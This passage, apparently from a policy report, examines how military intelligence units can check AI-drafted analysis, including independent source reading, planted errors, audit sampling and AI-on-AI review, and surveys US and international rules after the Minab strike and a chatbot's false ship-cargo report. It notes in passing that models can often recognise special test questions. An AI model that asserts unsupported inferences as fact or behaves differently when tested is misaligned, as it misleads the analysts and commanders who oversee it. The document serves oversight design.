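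Having analysts answer before they see the AI's answer is less effective against strong automation bias. The pathologists whom Rosbach and colleagues tested had already made their own estimates, and they still abandoned some correct ones for the AI's wrong ones. People may also defend an answer because they have written it down, as the West Point cadets perhaps did. A unit can tolerate this if a disagreement with the AI leads to a second look, but not if the analyst's answer is automatically accepted.

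This remedy takes up much of the time that the software saves, so a small staff can use it only for selected outputs. A less time-consuming change is to make correcting the software as easy as agreeing with it. In an experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes reviewing Maven's labels as quick and straightforward, but that helps only if rejecting a label is as quick as accepting it.

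### A second reader who starts from the sources

A second reviewer is more likely to catch what the first missed if they read the original sources, such as manifests and intercepts, instead of the AI summary. If both reviewers read the same summary, they will tend to miss the same errors, so the second review adds little.

The person checking an AI system's analysis should not know what the system concluded, and the questions they are given should not suggest an answer. "What does line 12 of this manifest list, and who ordered it?" is a better question than "Is this ship carrying nuclear components?" Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently so that the first reading does not influence the second.

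Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and leaves officers with "so much less visibility" into the data's origin. A second reader restores some of that visibility, but needs permission to see raw intercepts and may need to know a foreign language. Checking every report this way could nearly double a unit's work.

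### Directive 203 and stated confidence

US intelligence agencies already have rules that would expose many weak claims. The most important is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issues for all the agencies. It grew partly out of the intelligence failure over Iraq. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was one of several that expressed confidence without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring evaluations of whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty.

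The directive tells analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, to separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and to consider other explanations. When they state how likely something is, they must use fixed terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
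| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the manifest example, three steps, each 80% likely, lead to the conclusion that a ship is carrying pumps for a nuclear weapons program. The combined probability is 51%, so an editor who follows the directive has to write "roughly even chance". A commander would be less inclined to launch aircraft on that assessment than on one that said the pumps were aboard without qualification.

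The directive also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a 50% estimate that rests on one chatbot's guess about a buyer deserves low confidence. To keep readers from confusing the two, the directive prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

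A companion rule, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires enough information for readers to retrieve the sources, but only in the types of report that agencies designate. MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines* reports that a further standard, from December 2024, sets out how intelligence officers should cite generative AI. A trainer quoted by Federal News Network says this standard covers all-source analysis as well as open-source reporting. A prominent citation of this kind would have shown readers of the Chinese ship report that a chatbot was involved, which officials instead discovered when the operation was under way. Public accounts don't establish whether these rules covered the report.

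Directive 203 never mentions AI, and ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, the agencies' AI directive, refers analytic bias back to Directive 203. The requirements in Directive 203 still make sense for AI, but a chatbot can write "very likely" without having estimated anything. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting system rated its confidence at 90% but was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, according to Military Times. Stated confidence is useful only if a person derives it from the sources or the unit has compared the system's earlier statements with what happened. Between 80% and 95% of the judgments the system labeled "very likely" should have proved true.

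Agencies must train analysts in these standards every year and evaluate finished reports against them. Van Gelder (2019, *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*) questions whether different raters using the evaluation scale would agree and whether a high score indicates better analysis. A well-sourced report can still be wrong, as many readers of Curveball's reporting learned. But describing sources and doubts takes little work compared with gathering the intelligence, and it gives the next reader something specific to check.

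### Planted errors

Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert an image of a gun or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. An intelligence unit could similarly slip known mistakes into a queue of machine-drafted reports.

Rare things are hard to spot. In a laboratory experiment published by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people looked for tools among cluttered objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

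An analyst who reviews 50 outputs a day from a very reliable system may see one real error every 20 working days. Adding one planted error a day raises the total to 21 over the same period, for 2% more work. It also lets the agency measure the share of errors the analyst catches, which is otherwise very hard to learn. If the analyst catches 84 of 120 planted errors, the catch rate for errors of that kind is about 70%, give or take eight percentage points. Collecting 120 real errors would take about ten years.

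The software must remove each planted error after the review, or the unit will have created its own false report. Reviewers may also learn to recognise artificial mistakes, so copies of real ones are better. Reviewers who expect more errors will probably also doubt more reports that are sound, which can make results worse if reviewers are allowed to override the software. Planted errors therefore work best where an objection leads to a search for more evidence rather than an override.

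### Practice without the system

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators control a plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control was impractical. Imagery analysts could turn the software off one morning a week, plot a port's traffic themselves, then compare their map with the software's. They would still know what a normal morning looks like and would be better prepared if an enemy disabled the network.

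One morning a week is a tenth of an analyst's working time. Nobody seems to have measured how much practice imagery analysts need to keep their skills. The clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours within three months, which suggests that an annual exercise would be too infrequent.

Some tasks should stay with the machine. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because manual corrections make a crash more likely. According to the flight manual, they should stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. Pilots can practise recovering from a failed launch in a simulator, where a clumsy correction does no damage.

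### How large an audit must be

An auditor draws a random sample of past outputs and checks each one thoroughly. By the same calculation as for the 3/n bound, if a share p of all outputs is wrong, the sample size that gives a 95% chance of including at least one error is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Error rate | Sample needed if the auditor recognises every error | Sample needed if the auditor recognises half |
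|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The fewer errors an AI system makes, the more of its outputs reviewers have to check to find one. If each check costs $100, a 95% chance of finding at least one error costs about $30,000 at a 1% error rate and $300,000 at 0.1%. A manager who sees months of clean results will be tempted to shrink the audit, but a small audit of a good system would probably find nothing even if the error rate had doubled.

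The sample also takes time to accumulate. Suppose software translates 50,000 port notices a year, or 137 a day, and staff check one in 50. If a new version raised the error rate to 1%, staff would have to check 299 notices to have a 95% chance of seeing an error, which would take about 109 days. Under the Pentagon's policy of making new models available within 30 days of release, the unit might have changed models again by then. The unit would do better to read every notice for the first two or three days after each change and then return to sampling.

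Random audits are a poor way to find rare targets that the software has missed. In the missile-parts example, only about one in 200,000 ships without an alert carried the parts, so auditors would have to search about 600,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. They could test for such misses with much less work by planting images of known smuggling ships among the others, if the known cases resemble the unknown ones.

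Auditors should sample real work instead of relying on special test questions, which models can often recognise. Auditors choose which answers to check after the model has produced them, so the model cannot identify those answers in advance.

### Reporting mistakes and near misses

A unit can fix a fault after one mistake only if someone reports it. CSET recommends that the officer who records AI incidents in each unit also pass them to a higher authority, so that other commands can learn from one command's mistake. These reports should include near misses. The mistake about the Chinese ship harmed nobody, but other units' chatbots could make a similar one. The public learned of it only months later, from anonymous sources. Members of Congress have proposed a repository for such incidents.

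Analysts won't report their own mistakes if they expect to be punished for honest ones. ODNI's analytic ombuds, an independent official, hears concerns in confidence about bias or political pressure in intelligence. Analysts at other agencies must normally use their own agency's procedures first, and the confidentiality doesn't cover significant misconduct. A similar channel for AI mistakes would need to clearly protect analysts who admit they missed something.

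Public logs of AI incidents are a weak substitute. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor that draws on news articles and is meant to help people learn from AI errors. The AI-generated summary in its entry *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) states that Maven's recommendations resulted in civilian casualties, including a school bombing. Reporters have not established that Maven proposed the school in Minab as a target, so the summary may itself contain an AI error.

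Reports are more useful if they have consequences. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Hudson borrows the idea of an "error budget" from software engineering. When a service fails more often than its engineers have agreed to accept, they stop releasing new versions until they understand why. A targeting unit could freeze its software after a set number of confirmed misidentifications. A unit that wants to keep working may look for fewer errors, so someone outside the unit should count them.

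### Changes to Maven after Minab

The Minab strike led to the most extensive publicly known changes the US military has made to a decision support system. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the military's outdated record of the site had moved through the targeting process. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir then made dozens of changes, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information and must follow stricter procedures for updating information on old targets before a strike.

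These changes fit the failure well. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the strike. If they are right, adding this kind of software earlier might have helped more than keeping AI out of the process.

People could probably handle the extra warnings, based on a rough calculation with some invented numbers. If one in 1,000 of the 13,000 targets struck in 38 days was really a civilian building, and the software wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would raise about 650 false warnings. Investigating each for half an hour would take about eight and a half hours a day, roughly the work of one analyst.

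But Maven can't correct the official database, and it doesn't remove targets. Someone has to act on each warning. In 2019, an analyst's note about the same building never reached anyone who could use it. A safer rule would block the strike until a named person had resolved the warning and updated the record. The military has not published how many bad targets the new checks have caught, and some defense officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause another deadly error.

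### Whether one AI system can check another

A second AI system can read every source behind every report and doesn't get bored. But it adds little protection if it is often wrong about the same cases as the first.

Suppose one system identifies 10,000 buildings, a second system checks its work, and each is wrong about 2% of the buildings. If their errors are independent, the second will miss about four of the first's 200 errors. But if half of those 200 errors come from an outdated database that both systems use, the second will repeat them, and at least 100 errors will get through. That is about 25 times as many, even though neither system is less accurate.

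Besides sharing flawed data, different models can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong on one popular test, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Croxton reported that Maven has replaced several other military systems, which leaves fewer to compare.

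A buyer can test for this directly by measuring what share of the first system's known errors the second system catches, which can't be inferred from the second system's overall accuracy. Giving the second system different evidence is likely to help more than giving it different instructions. Maven's use of public information should therefore provide some independence, though an enemy could undermine it by labelling barracks as schools on public maps.

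### Matching the check to the consequence

No unit can afford all of these remedies for every output. Consider a maritime intelligence unit that uses AI for three kinds of work in a year, and checks each according to the harm an error could do:

| Output | Number a year | Check | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted port notices | 50,000 | A linguist rereads one in 50, at six minutes each | 100 |
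| Published assessments | 1,000 | A second analyst opens the source behind each main claim, at two hours per assessment | 2,000 |
| Findings that would start a military action against a nuclear power | 5 | Staff seek confirmation from evidence the model did not process, at 40 hours per finding | 200 |

The checks take 2,300 hours in total, the work of one or two analysts. Rereading every port notice would take 5,000 hours and do almost nothing to prevent a war. Under the scheme, analysts spend 400 times as long on a finding that could lead to military action as on a sampled notice.

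Two of these checks would have applied to the Chinese ship report. Before publication, a second analyst would have looked for a source that supported the claim about a nuclear weapons program, found none, and either removed the claim or labelled it as a chatbot's inference. If the report had gone out anyway, any plan to board the ship would have triggered the strictest check, because China has nuclear weapons.

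Evidence that the model did not process could include a customs record from the port of departure, an attaché's account of the loading, or an inspection at a friendly port. A second chatbot's summary of the same intercept would not count. A linguist's fresh reading of the intercept would be a useful source check, but it would not count either, because the intercept itself might be misleading.

Confirmation also has to be strong enough to justify acting. In the earlier calculation, even two independent reports would raise the probability of nuclear components to only 50%, so a commander might want a third before boarding. If an attaché watched the crew load furniture, that should count heavily against boarding.

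If no confirmation arrives in time, the navy can follow the ship and keep looking. The rule will sometimes let real missile parts through, and an adversary who knows of it may work harder to hide the second piece of evidence. For most cargoes, accepting these risks is better than risking a mistaken clash between nuclear powers. The rule would not stop a ship's crew from defending itself against an attack already under way. Even for missile warnings, which leave only minutes to respond, American officers look for confirmation from both satellites and ground radar.

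### The cost of time in war

Commanders value AI largely for its speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but that a human always made the final decision (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts think giving people less time to review targets raises the risk of error.

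Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. In the war with Iran, US forces struck an average of 342 targets a day. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 171 hours, or about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Repeating the review at six stages would take about 128 analysts. That is a small number compared with the more than 100,000 Maven users Harper reported, but Shanahan's difficulty finding targeting specialists suggests that skilled reviewers are scarce.

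The delay that human checks add to each target is harder to reduce than the staffing cost. A missile launcher may drive away within half an hour, but a building stays in place. The military had years to check the school in Minab before the first day of the war. Staff can review fixed targets in peacetime and update those reviews shortly before a strike, so that only mobile targets need hurried decisions.

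Speed may also matter less than commanders assume. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. This doesn't prove that slower targeting would have worked better, but it weakens the case for skipping a check to strike more buildings in a day.

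### Explanations and training

Dzindolet and colleagues found that explanations can make people trust a faulty system more. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping a readable record of an AI system's reasoning. It would help an auditor find where an analysis went wrong, but a reviewer who reads it first may follow a fluent argument to the wrong conclusion. It is safer for reviewers to open the source and form a view before reading the system's reasons.

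Kahn and colleagues recommend training alongside better design and processes. West Point's cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but they rejected correct advice about as often. A course that mainly teaches people to doubt AI may therefore reduce the first mistake but not the second.

Reviewers need practice at recognising both errors and outputs that are surprising but correct. A unit could mix surprising but correct outputs with the errors it plants, then show reviewers how often they wrongly rejected a correct one. Nobody seems to have tested this on analysts, but it would at least reveal reviewers who catch every error only because they object to everything.

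Training every Maven user for one day a year would take more than 100,000 working days. CSET recommends thorough training for all operators but official examinations only for those involved in lethal operations, so the most demanding requirement applies where mistakes can be fatal. An examination would be more informative if operators took it after months of using the system, when they have had time to become complacent.

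## What laws and policies require of human judgment

A unit that adopts such checks voluntarily can drop them when it gets busy. Rules could make the checks compulsory, but most rules on military AI concern the release of a weapon, and few cover the intelligence behind a commander's decision to release it.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense issued its main rule on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023. Under the 2023 version, both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, while semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected.

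The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word "a flexible term", because no single level of judgment fits every situation. A ship's guns may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a staff may have days to plan an attack on a bridge. The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive complained in War on the Rocks that myths about the policy discourage the military from building weapons the policy allows.

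The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before deployment, unless it belongs to certain defensive or non-lethal types. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases. The military must test weapons in realistic conditions against an adversary who is trying to defeat them, and test them again after changes. It must also give operators displays they can understand and training in the system's limits.

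These rules address several reasons a good record can mislead, but nobody has to measure how many of a system's errors its operators still catch after months of successful use.

The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it doesn't cover a chatbot that summarises shipping records. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, Maven would probably be classed as semi-autonomous, since people still choose the targets. It would then have to follow the rules on testing and training, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. The directive still wouldn't cover the chatbot, because it selects no targets.

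A new version of the directive is overdue. On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which required an update within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for clearer definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

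### International commitments

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy applies much more directly to analysis, because it covers decision support systems and software that combines intelligence, as well as weapons. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

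The declaration isn't legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. It also relies on training to prevent automation bias, and training may not be enough.

The first version, from February 2023, also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version that states began endorsing that November omitted this call. Because it included "informing," the call would have covered the analysis that reaches a president as well as the order to launch.

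China and the United States reached a narrower understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This public agreement between two nuclear rivals was useful, but it includes no way to verify compliance. It also covers only the decision itself, so a leader who launched missiles because of a false AI summary of an enemy attack would have complied with it.

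States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Even allies describe human control differently. Australia's coalition partners use three policy wordings, according to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development. Britain, for example, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

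The Geneva talks are about weapons. The UN General Assembly addressed other military uses of AI in a December 2024 resolution, but mainly to ask governments for their views.

### The warning that AI reports had to carry

Until June 2026, one American rule applied directly to intelligence written by AI. It was part of a framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, and it prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that let readers recognise this. The framework also prohibited agencies from removing humans from the loop for actions critical to informing a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

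Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship happened before then, in the spring, so the warning rule was probably still in force. The rule was aimed at almost exactly this mistake but did not prevent it. Officials discovered only late in the operation that an analyst had used AI, which suggests that the report carried no prominent warning. The analyst may have broken the rule or not known about it. The rule also may not have applied, because the report wasn't based "solely" on AI if the analyst had contributed to it.

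The new memorandum has its own safeguards. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and commanders remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. It gave officials 120 days to develop training on what current AI can and can't do, and 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems. That policy could bring the warning back, but the memorandum doesn't require it to. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's commitments on constitutional rights as "lip service".

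Directive 203, which requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, still applies to intelligence analysis, whoever or whatever drafts it.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill nearly every year. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version with the most detailed rules on military AI that Congress has seriously considered. The vote was 18 to 9, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot who wrote part of the AI text, voted against the bill because of its cost and the administration's lack of openness with Congress.

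The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to specify what it requires. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains, operators would need enough data to monitor a system and the ability to supervise it, step in or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection. A central repository would collect records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text also banned the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

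After the Minab strike, the records might have shown investigators whether software proposed the school as a target and which data it used. But a log of the software's reasoning doesn't show how long a reviewer looked at the target, which is the information missing from the argument about Lavender. The Pentagon's independent testing office would also have had to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, while the administration was proposing to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

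The nuclear ban has the same limit as the Lima statement. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out.

One provision in the Senate text did reach beyond weapons. It would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That would seem to include Maven, but the text doesn't specify what such judgment would involve.

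Other proposals were stricter. Gizmodo reported that Senator Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say over any action by an autonomous weapon and protect whistleblowers. An older bill explicitly covered decision support. *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation AWARE Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Welch, 2024) proposed a risk assessment every year and another whenever a supplier updated the underlying model. These assessments would have suited a new chatbot with no track record, but the bill covered only decision support that directly serves weapons or targeting.

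The bill was not yet law on 9 December 2026. The previous day, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released a text negotiated from its own June version and the one the House passed on 22 July. Both chambers still had to vote on this text before the president could sign it. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences.

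It is unconfirmed whether the committee's rules on human judgment survived the negotiations. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the section headings on procurement, research and testing do not mention human judgment, though one concerns autonomy requirements for unmanned ships. The rules could appear later in the bill, which also contains the annual law on the intelligence agencies.

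The House Armed Services Committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, promises faster development of autonomous systems and does not mention human judgment, but one page leaves out most of a bill this size. *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that negotiators had dropped other measures, including plans for closer intelligence sharing with Israel. The June provisions are therefore best treated as a proposal until someone confirms that they are in the final text.

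### Which rules cover a mistaken report about a ship's cargo

The Chinese ship case is a good test of these rules, because the error occurred in an intelligence report and nobody had yet fired a weapon.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Would it have applied to the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably in force, revision overdue | No, the chatbot was not part of a weapon |
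| Political Declaration | Voluntary | Yes, as a promise to train users and approvers |
| US–China statement | Voluntary | No, it covers only the use of nuclear weapons |
| 2024 rule on warnings | Rescinded in June 2026 | Yes, if the report was based solely on AI |
| Directive 203 | In force | Yes, if the report counted as intelligence analysis |
| Senate committee's June text | Proposal, survival unconfirmed | Perhaps, as a near miss to record |

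The committee's rule on planning attacks might not have applied, since boarding a ship isn't obviously an attack. Even if it had, the commanders could have satisfied it, because they considered a report, judged that the cargo was dangerous and planned an operation that might have been sensible if the report had been true. Requiring human judgment does little good if nobody has to check the information it is based on.

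Older law comes closer to requiring that check. The San Remo Manual, an influential but non-binding summary of the law of naval warfare, allows a warship in wartime to stop and search a neutral merchant ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is subject to capture. A chatbot's unsupported inference would be a poor basis for suspicion, but a commander who received it in a normal intelligence report might reasonably think the grounds were good.

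The rules for attacks are stricter. Under the laws of war, people who plan an attack must take feasible precautions to verify that the target is military. That duty applied to the school in Minab, whether or not AI was used. But it doesn't specify who must open the original evidence, and what is "feasible" depends partly on how much time and staff a command has chosen to provide.

Just Security's comparison of the bills introduced in 2026 notes that autonomous weapons are only one of the military uses of AI that can harm civilians. They may get most of the attention because they are easier to regulate. A weapon has a clear moment of release and a commander responsible for it, while an analytical error may pass through five offices before it does harm. Most intelligence reports never lead to the use of force, so a law that required a full investigation of every AI-assisted paragraph would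 waste a great deal of work. It would be more practical to require the investigation only when someone proposes to use force because of a report.

### Flexibility and binding rules

The administration mainly argues that slow adoption endangers American forces. In the June memorandum, it blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and accuses rivals of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. It relies on the chain of command to keep people accountable.

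There is a good case for flexible rules, because missile defence and the boarding of a merchant ship need different checks, and a single procedure set by law would be wrong for at least one of them. Models also change every few months. A badly written statute can stay in place for a decade, whereas the memorandum requires the Pentagon to review Directive 3000.09 every year.

Many legislators reply that officials can change or waive a policy exactly when they are in a hurry. A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision, including shorter testing and less room for commanders' judgment. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide", however good the AI is. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push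 human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, sponsored by members of both parties, that would write human oversight into federal law.

The history of the 2024 warning rule supports the legislators' position. A president created the rule without a vote in Congress, and the next president removed it with one sentence.

But a statute might change less than its sponsors hope. If Congress requires "appropriate" judgment without defining it, a commander who spends 20 seconds on each target can claim to have complied. In Responsible Statecraft, John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict warned that national security laws often let the president waive their requirements. He suggested that Congress should instead have to vote before the military uses a risky system. Another critic asked what penalty anyone would face for breaking the rules.

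The Pentagon may also go ahead without new legislation. In November 2026, officials planning a new command for drones and other autonomous systems wrote that the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

The proposed records and incident repository avoid some of these problems. They wouldn't require a commander to deliberate about a missile for a set time, and they would produce evidence about how often the software and its reviewers fail. That evidence would include analysts' mistakes only if the repository covered chatbots as well as weapons.

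### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier may restrict uses of its AI that the law allows. Axios traces the tension to the use of AI in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of its models. Townhall (2026) reports that Anthropic refused because it considered the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and feared mass surveillance if the government removed its safeguards.

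Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement in February that the company could not in good conscience agree. He added that it supported most military work, including intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but that it would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court.

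In June, Trump's memorandum applied the government's position to all suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The Pentagon is right that an elected government, rather than a software company, should decide how a country fights. It would also be dangerous if a supplier could switch off a system during a battle. But Anthropic knows a great deal about how its models fail. And a promise to use them lawfully offers little protection where the law has few requirements.

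Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about weapons and surveillance, but both wanted the military to use AI for intelligence analysis. Neither the limits Anthropic sought nor the terms the Pentagon demanded would have stopped an analyst from asking a chatbot what a Chinese ship was carrying.
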